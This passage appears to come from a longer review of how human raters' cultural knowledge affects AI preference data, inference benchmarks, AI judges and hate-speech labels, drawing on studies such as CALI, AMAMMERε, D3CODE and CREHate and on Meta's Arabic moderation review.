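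InstructGPT's raters mainly judged answers to messages that OpenAI's customers had sent, and saw only the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that a rater may infer a different intention from the one the user had. The later instructions, which OpenAI used for its final evaluations, told raters to be "sensitive to internationality" and gave the example that "football" shouldn't mean American football. This helps with words a rater already knows to be ambiguous, but few people outside the durian trade would know that "pillow" has another meaning there.

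Community Alignment combines both methods. Its raters wrote some prompts themselves and also worked through a prepared set of 1,146, which a language model had drafted in English and professional translators had put into the other languages, so people in different countries judged versions of the same requests. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and raters gave written reasons for 44% of comparisons. These reasons make the data unusually useful for studying disagreement, because they may show whether a rater misunderstood an answer or simply disliked it. However, the prepared prompts went to everybody rather than to the people who knew most about each one.

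Meta also changed how it generated the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to offer several versions of the same answer, so raters have little to choose between and may not see the kind of answer they want. To fix this, they had one model write several answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling. On everyday prompts, the share of four-answer sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%.

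This matters for errors too, because a rater who knows durian can reward an answer that mentions the fruit stall only if the model produces one. Asking for answers that reflect diverse values may not be enough. A model that mistakes the Golden Pillow, a durian variety, for bedding could give separate answers about thrift, comfort and supporting local shops that all recommend a pillow.

HelpSteer3 came closest to matching items with raters who had the relevant knowledge. Nvidia took prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and divided them into General, STEM (science and mathematics), Code and Multilingual. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language. The traveller's question is in English and involves no science or code, so it would count as General. Nobody in Thailand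 rated General items. Thailand supplied 0.3% of the multilingual raters, but Thai was not one of the 13 languages.

Matching raters to prompts by language can also be too coarse. Chinese made up 30% of the multilingual items, and Nvidia did not distinguish simplified from traditional characters when choosing prompts. Its raters included people in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A fluent reader in Beijing could have met Nvidia's requirement and received a question about temple customs in Taipei while knowing little about them.

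A diverse pool of raters helps less than one might expect if questions are not matched to raters who know the subject. Suppose one rater in fifty knows that a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian, and the developer sends each question to three raters at random. The chance that at least one of them knows is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. In a pool of 6,000, 120 people would know, but about 94% of questions about Golden Pillows would still go to none of them. Matching need not be technically difficult. OpenAI's website for the 2020 summarisation project kept a profile for each rater and let the researchers send different comparisons to different people.

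### Time, searching and skipping

Nvidia encouraged its raters to check claims with a search engine but banned AI tools. Community Alignment instructed its raters to rely solely on their own opinion and avoid the influence of "social media trends, news articles, or other sources of information".

That instruction makes sense for a project about preferences. If Meta wants to know whether people in Brazil prefer a religious or a secular condolence message, a newspaper's opinion would only interfere. But it also applied to travel and dining recommendations, where an answer can be factually wrong. A conscientious rater could reasonably conclude that looking up an unfamiliar dish was against the rules.

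Searching also takes time. PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, including the opening survey. Even if all of that time had gone to the exchanges, each would have averaged less than four minutes to write a message, wait, read the answers and rate them. This is an average, not a limit, and nothing suggests that the researchers hurried anyone, but it leaves little time to research an unfamiliar custom. OpenAI's interface displayed the total time spent, and Community Alignment told raters to take their time.

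The form of payment affects who bears the cost of a search. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and Community Alignment's vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90 depending on country and education. An hourly rate pays raters for searching if it covers all the time they work. Raters paid a fixed fee per item would lose money by searching, and would lose the most on the least familiar items, which most need checking.

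Requiring written explanations may also affect the ratings. Nvidia's full task required an explanation of at least 50 words for each answer and at least another 10 for the choice between them. Having to explain a choice may make raters look again, but it may also push them towards whichever answer is easier to defend. Most people would find the department store easier to defend than a fruit stall they don't understand.

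Vendors may train raters to sound more or less certain. Nvidia's General, STEM and Code raters, managed by one company, often called one answer clearly "better", while its multilingual raters, managed by another, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have encouraged stronger judgements, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

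Raters need a way to skip or flag items they know they can't judge. OpenAI let raters skip an item if the task was "very unclear", and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Nvidia's raters could flag items that required another language or coding skill, as well as items about recent events or risky advice. The guidelines have no flag for missing cultural knowledge, so a rater who can't tell whether a wedding custom is real still has to choose.

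Nvidia offered the option "Neither response is valid" and dropped any item if even one rater chose it. If both answers recommended that the traveller buy bedding, a single rater who knew durian could keep the pair out of the training data. But if one answer mentioned the fruit stall, that rater would prefer it, and the others could still prefer the answer that mentioned the department store.

### What is left for general raters

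Developers have been moving some of this work away from general raters. Wang and colleagues argue that harder tasks need specialists, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025 despite having the strongest models. On other items, automatic checks or AI models have replaced human raters.

These changes reassign the items that are easiest to classify. A proof goes to a mathematician or a proof checker, a program to an engineer or a set of tests, and a letter in Korean to someone who reads Korean and probably knows a good deal about Korea as well.

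The traveller's question doesn't look as if it needs special knowledge, because it uses simple English words and appears to be about shopping. Much of what travellers, migrants and people with relatives abroad ask is similar, such as what to bring to a dinner in Tbilisi, whether a Nigerian colleague's remark was a joke, or what a cousin in Manila means by a nickname. Universities rarely offer degrees in these subjects, and software can rarely check the answers. Unless the developer can recognise such questions, they will go to general raters or to an AI model used in the raters' place.

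To send these items to in-culture raters, a developer would first have to notice that they concern a particular culture, so the person or program sorting the prompts would need some of the same knowledge as the rater. For example, a sorter who mistook a Golden Pillow for bedding would file the question under home furnishings.

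## Judgements of fact and inference by raters from different cultures

To measure how often raters make mistakes because they lack cultural knowledge, researchers need questions that have checkable answers and leave little room for taste. Preference pairs are poorly suited to this because raters may choose an answer for reasons other than correctness, such as its tone. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, especially natural language inference.

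In natural language inference, the rater takes one statement (the premise) as true and decides whether another (the hypothesis) follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or remains open (neutral). In the item about Dan and his Golden Pillow, the correct label for the hypothesis that he bought bedding is contradiction. A rater who takes the name literally will choose entailment, which is a factual error rather than a difference in values.

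People rarely treat an inference task as strict logic. They fill gaps in the premise with what usually happens where they live.

### The boy with the bat

Huang and Yang give an example from SNLI, a widely used 2015 dataset whose premises are photo captions. In the caption, a boy outdoors hits a ball with a bat while others watch. The hypothesis is that he is playing in a baseball game, and the official label is entailment.

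The official label, entailment, is correct only if the game is baseball. The caption doesn't name the game, and the most common bat-and-ball game in India is cricket, so the right label is neutral. An Indian rater who chose contradiction because they assumed the boy was playing cricket would be making the same mistake as the raters who assumed baseball and chose entailment. But the Indian rater would be marked wrong against the official label, as would a careful rater who chose neutral. A developer who screened raters with items like this would be selecting partly for people who grew up in the United States.

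Huang and Yang built CALI to look for such cases. They collected customs that earlier research suggested would differ between the United States and India, such as those around tipping, bargaining and weddings, and added some that probably wouldn't. ChatGPT drafted most of the sentences, and the researchers edited them and removed names and countries. The resulting dataset had 900 premises with three hypotheses each, or 2,700 pairs. They recruited 125 workers in the United States and 35 in India through Mechanical Turk, and asked them to label the pairs in the context of their own culture.

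The researchers discarded the 30% of pairs on which neither group agreed strongly. The majority labels of the two groups differed on about 30% of the rest, which is around 570 pairs, or a fifth of the original 2,700.

The 30% measures how often a reading depends on whose customs the reader has in mind. It is not an error rate, because the workers were supposed to answer from their own culture. Tipping is optional in India, so an Indian worker who took a tip as a sign that the diner liked the service was probably right about India, just as an American who drew no such conclusion was probably right about the United States. The researchers wrote the sentences largely to bring out such differences, so the share would presumably be much lower in ordinary requests to a chatbot.

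Some of the pairs show how unfamiliarity could cause an error. In one, someone asks a woman whether a problem with violence is common, and she replies, "No, it's common." An American reader takes the "no" as disagreement, so the reply seems to contradict itself. Huang and Yang explain it as a form of politeness in Indian English, in which a speaker accepts a contradiction to avoid causing offence. If a chatbot wrote that line for a character in Delhi, an American rater might well mark it as a mistake.

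### Culture, carelessness and chance

Carelessness or weak English could also make two groups of workers disagree. To check for this, Huang and Yang included control questions that should have the same answer everywhere. The American workers got 87% of them right and the Indian workers 84%. They also discarded the labels of anyone who scored below 60%, about 16% of the total. The remaining gap in general skill is too small to explain much of the disagreement.

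Ambiguous wording doesn't seem to explain it either. When the researchers gave both groups 50 premises from a collection of ambiguous sentences, the groups differed on only five (10%). With so few, the comparison is rough.

Chance is harder to rule out because workers within each country agreed only moderately with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.58, depending on the country and the label, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When only a few people decide each majority, even two groups from the same city will differ on some pairs. Randomly splitting the American workers into two groups and comparing their majorities would show how much of the 30% comes from chance.

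Workers could also misjudge content from their own culture. In one item, the premise was that it is easy to overdose on America's many national and regional parks, and the hypothesis was that visiting them is free. The premise doesn't establish whether visits are free, but some workers answered from what they knew about parks. Huang and Yang saw this in both groups when the content concerned their own background. Taking a majority vote removed most of the effect. Still, in-culture raters may be more likely than outsiders to ignore the text and answer from prior knowledge.

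### Questions set in Ghana and the United States

A question that names its setting can have a right answer even where customs differ. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) describes a test made of such questions, called AMAMMERε after the Akan word for culture. Each of its 175 questions has three versions, one set in Ghana, one set in the United States and one with no place specified. When asked where a person might save coins, Ghanaian participants gave the top rating to a susu box, and Americans gave it to a piggy bank.

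Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from three well-known tests of common sense, choosing those whose official answers Ghanaians would probably dispute. The main crowdsourcing platforms were not accessible in Ghana, so the researchers recruited volunteers, 140 Ghanaian and 101 American. Volunteers from each country wrote correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Others rated each answer from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and in a last round volunteers chose the best of four answers. The researchers kept a question only if at least three quarters of the raters chose the same answer and that answer matched the earlier ratings. This removed 50 of 225 questions for each country.

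In the last round, two of the four answers came from each country, so the Ghanaians saw American answers, but they judged them as answers to a question about Ghana. They had to say how the Owusu family would prepare chicken for Bronya, which is Christmas in Ghana. The Americans had to say how the Johnson family would prepare it for Christmas, and were not asked about the Owusus. A Ghanaian who rejected an American way of serving chicken was therefore not making a judgement about the Johnsons. Acquaye and colleagues give no figures for how either group judged the other's answers.

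Another question suggests what might happen if the groups changed places. In it, Kojo, who is married with two small children, wants to make Bronya more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is to make sure there is enough food and drink and some fun games. Another option is to decorate a tree, put presents under it and hang lights on the porch. According to Acquaye and colleagues, some places in Ghana have Christmas trees, but these are mostly institutions, not private homes.

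A dictionary definition can make a rater more confident without improving the answer. An American who had never seen the word "Bronya" would have to guess. One who looked it up and learned that it means Christmas would probably choose the tree and feel sure about it. Five of the seven language models whose answers the researchers print, all from 2024 or earlier, chose the tree.

The test can't measure how often Ghanaians and Americans disagree about everyday life, because the researchers looked for disagreement at every stage. When the two groups' favourite answers were too similar, the researchers moved down the list until they found a pair that differed.

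Some official answers are also more firmly correct than others. Acquaye and colleagues follow cultural consensus theory, which treats the answer that members of a culture share as the correct one. This works well for the name of a festival but less well for how to dry herbs, where Ghanaians preferred the sun and Americans a food dehydrator. A dehydrator would work in Accra too, so a rater who chose it for a Ghanaian household would have missed what is usual there without saying anything false about drying herbs. The volunteers were mostly young, and many of the Ghanaians came from the Greater Accra region, so an older person in the north might have good reason to disagree with the official answer.

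### Native speakers correct a machine

Chomphooyod and colleagues come closer to counting errors, although they counted a machine's errors. For SEA-NLI, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write premises, hypotheses and labels based on Wikipedia topics from eight Southeast Asian countries. Twenty-seven native speakers then checked the results and changed the labels of 192 of the 2,160 pairs in the finished dataset (8.89%).

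The way the researchers chose pairs may have raised this figure. To remove easy pairs, they kept only those on which two simpler programs disagreed with GPT-5.2's label. A program may disagree with a label because the label is wrong, so mislabeled pairs were more likely to be kept than correctly labeled ones. On the other hand, the native speakers were checking existing labels, and people often accept a plausible suggestion, which may have lowered the figure.

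The number of checkers for the final dataset also differed between countries. Thailand had eight and the Philippines had one, so the "majority vote" for 331 pairs was a single person's opinion.

The appendices describe a measure that could have provided nearly direct evidence of unfamiliarity errors. The checkers rated their own understanding of the cultural context from 1, if the culture was foreign to them and they had to rely entirely on the background information supplied, to 5, if they belonged to the culture and grasped its slang and traditions instinctively. The evidence would be a finding that checkers who gave themselves a 2 mislabelled more pairs than those who gave themselves a 5.

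Chomphooyod and colleagues report how much the checkers agreed, how relevant they found the topics and how natural they found the language, but not how accuracy varied with familiarity. That comparison might not have revealed much, because low familiarity scores were probably rare. All the checkers were native speakers, and three people from each country had screened the topics, partly for familiarity, before GPT-5.2 wrote anything.

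### The wrong porridge

Accepting a false claim is harder to study than rejecting a true one, because the rater notices nothing odd. Researchers can at least ask people who know the culture to identify the mistakes a rater could miss.

For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o draft prompts about family life, religion, greetings, etiquette and festivals in ten countries. They kept 983 prompts that most of the people they asked from the relevant country found true to their culture. Four image generators produced 3,637 pictures from these prompts. Three raters judged each picture, all nationals of the country concerned who were born there and had spent most of their childhood there.

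One prompt asked for Chinese villagers gathering for a feast of porridge at the Laba Festival. Two raters objected that the porridge in the picture was not Laba porridge, and one explained that Laba porridge has at least eight ingredients. Polish raters rejected a picture meant to show a platter of pierogi because the dumplings in it were not pierogi. A picture meant to show families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year instead showed baozi, which are filled buns. Someone who didn't know these dishes would probably see the requested porridge and dumplings and approve all three pictures.

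Nobody tested this, however. Nayak and colleagues do not report any ratings of the same pictures by outsiders, so their results show what in-culture raters catch but not what outsiders would miss.

Their headline figure is easy to misread for the same reason. In 44% of cases, raters gave a picture less than full marks for matching its prompt. But many of the faults had little to do with culture. When the prompt asked for two German friends hugging in a café, the raters complained that they could hardly see a hug, which anyone could have noticed. (They also complained about the beer, which they didn't think belonged in a café.)

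Nayak and colleagues call a fault explicit when the picture lacks something the prompt names, and implicit when it lacks something people from the culture would expect. Implicit faults played a part in about half of the low ratings, or roughly 22% of all ratings. Outsiders would notice some implicit faults and miss some explicit ones, so these figures don't measure how much an outsider would miss. A Hindu wedding without a priest or a sacred fire has an implicit fault, but many people outside India would notice it. The porridge is an explicit fault because the prompt names the festival, but few people outside China would spot it.

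The two raters who rejected the porridge agreed about the fact, but one scored it 0 out of 1 and the other 0.5 because they differed over how much the fact mattered. This happened with other pictures too, and may partly explain why agreement across the whole dataset was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low agreement among in-culture raters therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about their own culture.

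Raters can still be wrong about people in their own country. One rater objected to a picture of Sikh children in an Indian classroom because Sikh girls don't wear turbans, although some do. The rater met every requirement for an Indian rater, but the study used countries as a stand-in for cultures, and most Indians aren't Sikhs. A Sikh from another country, such as Canada, might have judged that picture better.

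### AI judges as outsiders

We found no study in which people from inside and outside a culture judge the same AI answers against verified facts, though one may exist. The closest we found compare people who know a culture with AI judges.

For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers looked for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written texts for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The texts were stories, creative ideas and practical advice. In one story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine appeared as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. In another, a character in Bangladesh went to a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

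These details are hard to look up because no encyclopedia would contradict the claim that a character smelled jasmine. The researchers tried an automatic method that checks a text's claims against Wikipedia or Google Search, and it did badly at finding the errors that native speakers had marked. It scored 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A human rater with a search engine might do better, but would first have to suspect that a detail like the jasmine was wrong.

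AI judges that read the texts and marked errors directly did better, but even the best found only 48% of the errors that native speakers had found. The judges were fairly good at catching language slips and plain factual mistakes. They were worst at noticing when a text left out something essential, and the strongest judges found no more than 31% of those omissions.

Native speakers missed a good deal too. They marked an average of 2.26 errors per text, while the finished dataset has about seven. Two AI judges that had marked the same texts supplied the rest, and their suggestions counted only if both native speakers accepted them. Some of these were probably errors the native speakers had overlooked, but others may have been borderline cases that looked worse once pointed out.

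*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test made of riddles from different communities, found that AI judges agreed with human scorers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that were simply correct. The judges were also too generous to the strongest models. Two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A person who knew the standard answer but little else about the culture might make similar mistakes, and good average agreement would hide them.

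A judge can also give a reasonable score for the wrong reason. Nayak and colleagues tested an automatic judge based on GPT-4o on their pictures. Its scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts correlated at 0.30 with the human ratings, not far below the 0.38 between human raters. But its written explanations had little in common with the raters' complaints, averaging 2.19 out of 5 for overlap.

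None of these percentages carries over to human raters, because an AI judge differs from a human outsider. A large model's training data include far more about Bangladesh than most people in Chicago will ever read, but the model may not use that information when it matters. In 2023, Huang and Yang found that GPT-4 answered 93% of their questions about Indian customs correctly. But when they supplied the relevant custom, Indian or American, and asked how it changed an inference, GPT-4 was right only 71% of the time. A human outsider would probably know fewer of the customs, and might be better or worse at applying them.

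Acquaye and colleagues already have the questions needed to test people from outside each culture: 175 set in Ghana and 175 set in the United States, each with an answer that at least three quarters of the local raters chose. If the two groups of volunteers exchanged questions, researchers could compare each group's mistakes on the other country's questions with its mistakes on its own. The difference would be a first estimate of how often people misjudge everyday facts because they don't know the culture.

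## Judgements of offence and dialect by raters from different cultures

Developers also pay people to judge whether a text is offensive, hateful or threatening. They use these safety labels to build filters and teach chatbots what to avoid. A rater who doesn't know the culture behind a text can mistake harmless speech for hostility, or miss hostility that a local would recognise.

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but someone who doesn't know the idiom may take it for an insult. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran both sentences through Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowdworkers' labels. The first received a toxicity score of 95% and the second less than 10%.

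Suppose a man asks a chatbot to end a note to his neighbour with a line from a hymn sung in their town only at funerals. A local rater might read the line as a threat, while an outsider sees only a hymn. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that automated systems make both kinds of mistake because they judge a message's words and not what it does. (Two of the three work for a vendor, Tuteliq.) A human rater who knows the words but not the custom is in a similar position.

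Two people who both know what "his ass" means in that sentence can still disagree about whether it is offensive. Most researchers have measured only how much raters disagree, so their results don't by themselves show that anyone misunderstood.

### Offence in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. The raters judged 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each comment. All the raters said they read and wrote English well.

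The comments came from social media collections that already had toxicity labels. Half had earlier scores suggesting that people would disagree about them, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Raters therefore probably disagreed more about these comments than they would about ordinary ones.

In a companion analysis of the same ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found reliable differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries), both at 0.80. The regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of raters who had received a definition of extremely offensive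 language.

These differences are small next to those between individuals, which accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. A developer who knows only that a rater lives in Latin America can predict very little about how that person will rate a comment.

The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. Two of these values, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the regional differences. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for Purity was 0.05. These are correlations, and fairly weak ones, but they fit the idea that some raters understand a comment equally well but disagree about how much it matters.

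However, the researchers didn't measure what raters knew about the people and events in the comments, so they couldn't compare the effect of values with that of missing knowledge. One comment accused an unnamed man of being a child predator and challenged "trumpers" to defend him. Most raters in Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region called it offensive, and most in North America, Western Europe, the Arab countries and the Sinosphere did not. The comment is about American politics, but the split between regions doesn't follow any obvious difference in how well people there know the subject.

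### Hate speech in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mainly American collection and gathered 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. They recruited 1,061 raters in those four countries and the United States. Five raters from each country labelled each post as hate or non-hate, and the majority decided the country's label.

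The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the 1,580 posts. Labels from Singapore and South Africa differed most, on 26% of posts, while those from Australia and Britain differed on about 16%.

Raters in some countries seem to have misjudged certain posts because they lacked background knowledge. One post joked that trees in Harlem provide free public transport. The joke compares Black people to monkeys, but only readers who know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York will understand it. Most South African raters labelled it non-hate, while majorities in the other four countries labelled it hate. More than three quarters of the South African raters were Black, so indifference to anti-Black racism seems an unlikely explanation. Another post contained an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hate,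 but most in the United States and Singapore did not, perhaps because few of them knew the word.

Australian and British raters labelled a post complaining that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude as hate, but Singaporean raters did not. The Singaporeans presumably knew the context best, so this disagreement needs a different explanation. Singapore's Malays are nearly all Muslim, but only about 5% of the Singaporean raters were. Raters can understand a remark about a minority in their own culture and still judge it less harmful than members of that minority would.

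To estimate how much disagreement chance alone would produce, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five from the 25 ratings of each post, ignoring country. The two groups' majorities agreed on about 81% of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, only about two percentage points less. For Singapore and South Africa the gap was seven points, which is far too large to be due to chance but much smaller than their headline disagreement rate of 26%. The random groups mixed people from different countries, so they don't show how often two groups from the same country would disagree. The researchers also recruited raters in Singapore and South Africa through different platforms.

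Lee and colleagues examined the reasons for disagreement in a sample of 400 posts. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, mainly sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, mainly personal bias on divisive topics. Missing information and careless labelling together accounted for the remaining 18% or so. On this account, missing cultural knowledge explains only a small part of the disagreement.

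But two of the researchers assigned these reasons by reading the posts, without asking the raters. They usually inferred personal bias from the topic, because they couldn't know what the raters believed. Some unfamiliarity is also counted under other categories. A rater may miss sarcasm because it depends on a local reference, and the researchers placed Singaporean and South African English under "ungrammatical". So more than 18% of the disagreements may involve missing knowledge, and nobody has a better estimate for these posts.

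### Saying "I don't understand"

If raters noticed when they lacked the knowledge to judge a text, a developer could let them abstain and send the text to someone else. Both datasets let raters abstain, and the results are puzzling.

In D3CODE, raters could choose "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it most often, about 6% of the time, even though the comments were in English and came from English-language platforms. The figure was 4% in the Indian region, 3% in the Arab countries and Latin America, and 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa.

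Davani and colleagues suggest that having only English comments may explain the regional differences, but on its own that would produce the opposite pattern.

Differences in the raters' gender and age explain little of the four-point gap in abstention rates between North America and sub-Saharan Africa. Women abstained more than men (5% against 3%) and made up 59% of the North American raters but only 41% of those in sub-Saharan Africa. Going by these averages, the difference in gender would account for less than half a percentage point of the gap. People over 50 abstained slightly more than younger people, and there were more of them in North America, but this would add even less.

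Reluctance to admit confusion is a more promising explanation. Raters may worry that answering "I don't understand" makes them look lazy or incompetent, and those who depend more on the income have more to lose. Someone reading in a second language may also blame a garbled comment on their own comprehension and guess, whereas a native speaker may feel entitled to say that it makes no sense.

Some raters may also have abstained less because they didn't notice what they were missing. An American may realise that the comment about the child predator leaves out the man's identity, and that his identity matters. A reader who knows less about American politics could take the comment as a general insult and rate it without hesitation. Davani and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. Asking raters to explain each comment in their own words would help distinguish between the explanations.

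Raters in CREHate saw posts from their own country and from others, so we can compare how often each group chose "I don't know" for familiar and unfamiliar posts.

| Raters | Australian posts | British posts | Singaporean posts | South African posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Britain | 7.5% | 5.0% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Singapore | 5.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
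| South Africa | 8.4% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| United States | 2.7% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

Raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa all abstained least on posts from their own country. Australians were nearly three times as likely to abstain on South African posts as on Australian ones. So at least some raters notice when they don't know enough to judge a post.

These rates are probably too low, because the instructions encouraged people to choose hate or non-hate "as far as possible" and warned that the researchers might reject the work of anyone who repeatedly answered "I don't know". The American raters hardly used that option, even though North Americans were among the most frequent abstainers in D3CODE. Lee and colleagues had recruited the American raters from the most experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, and suggest that such workers may avoid answering "I don't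 know". A platform's rules and its workers' habits may therefore affect abstention at least as much as nationality does.

A developer can therefore learn something from a rise in abstentions when the same raters move from one kind of material to another. Comparing abstention rates between groups is much riskier. Taken at face value, the D3CODE figures would suggest that sub-Saharan Africans understood the comments better than North Americans, and a developer who accepted this might stop looking for misreadings in the group that reported the least confusion.

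Lee and colleagues collected ratings until each post had five definite labels from each country. When an Australian said they didn't know what a South African post meant, another Australian rated it instead, and that person may simply have been more willing to guess.

### Telling raters about the dialect

In 2019, Sap, Card and colleagues tried to test directly whether raters would choose differently if they knew more, which comparing countries can't show. They gave different raters different information about the same tweets.

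Researchers widely used two public datasets from 2017 and 2018 to train hate speech detectors. Tweets that a program identified as African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A detector trained on the first dataset wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white Americans.

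The correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. The 2017 dataset came from a Twitter search for words on a list of hate terms, some of which are friendly among Black speakers and insulting from others. The search could have returned both friendly uses that raters mislabelled and hostile uses.

For the experiment, Sap, Card and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to three separate sets of workers on Mechanical Turk. The first set saw only the text. The researchers also told the second set each tweet's likely dialect and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. They asked the third set to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect. Five workers in each set rated each tweet. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

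| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. The tweets stayed the same, but raters gave more than a fifth fewer "yes" answers to the first question when they had a little information about where the tweets came from.

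The experiment still doesn't completely isolate unfamiliarity. On the second question, the change was statistically reliable only for the workers who had to consider race. If workers had misread the tweets and understood them properly once they were told the dialect, one might expect their own reactions to change too. Some may instead have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility raised by Sap, Card and colleagues, who note that 75% of their workers were white. Telling workers that a phrase is in African American English also doesn't tell them what it means. They may have understood the tweets no better than before and given the people who wrote them the benefit of the doubt.

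Giving a tweet the benefit of the doubt is a mistake if it really is abusive. The sample included tweets from every toxicity category, but the researchers reported a single result for all the tweets in African American English, so it isn't clear whether the extra information mainly corrected false alarms or also led workers to excuse abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that drawing attention to an author's race or dialect can sometimes strengthen a rater's prejudice.

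Two years later, a team with some of the same members tested whether raters' race and beliefs affected their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of which were in African American English and contained no swearing or racism. White and Black raters found these five about equally offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Raters' race again made no reliable difference for posts in the dialect, but conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive than liberal raters did.

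This counts against the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which white raters mislabel the dialect because they don't know it and Black raters label it correctly because they do. But race is a poor measure of who knows the dialect. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that many people who aren't Black now use it online, and that Black Americans differ in how they see it. Only about 83 people in the first study, or 13%, were Black. Neither study tested whether raters understood the posts, so the results don't show which white raters misread them, as the white pupils did when they took a letter about ritual insults for an account of a fight.

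The same researchers found a much stronger pattern for posts that were hostile to Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs considered these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57 in the first study). In one post, the writer said they didn't like Black doctors and called this dislike a "preference". Understanding that post takes no special cultural knowledge. A rater who lets harmful content pass may understand it fully, in which case teaching them more about the culture would not change the label.

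### Moderators and Arabic dialects

Social media companies employ moderators to make similar judgements, and a wrong decision can immediately remove a post or restrict a user's account. Matching moderators with posts can be hard in Arabic. According to the Middle East Institute, the standard written language of news and political speech differs considerably from spoken dialects. A Moroccan moderator could easily read a newspaper from Gaza and still misunderstand a joke posted there.

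In May 2021, during an outbreak of violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories, civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech on its platforms, and also reported a rise in antisemitic content. Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, published in September 2022, recommended, among other things, that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect and region.

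BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of users, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR said one possible cause of the wrongful removals was that Meta hadn't sent some Arabic posts to moderators who understood the dialect, and that Meta should investigate this. It didn't report how many posts went to the wrong moderators or how many of those the moderators misjudged.

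Several other factors could have produced the same pattern. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Its rules against praising designated terrorist organisations affected Palestinians more, partly because Hamas, which governed Gaza, was one of those organisations. On the busiest days, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta didn't have enough moderators for either language.

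A worker at an outsourcing company added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms, which hid it from search results. The worker was copying from a United States Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, but many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Someone who knew of the mosque would have had good reason to check, but BSR doesn't say what the worker knew, and even someone who knew of it could still have made the mistake while copying a long list in a hurry.

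BSR also suggests that moderators lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise some antisemitic posts, and that the people setting policy didn't cover enough of the languages in which such posts appeared.

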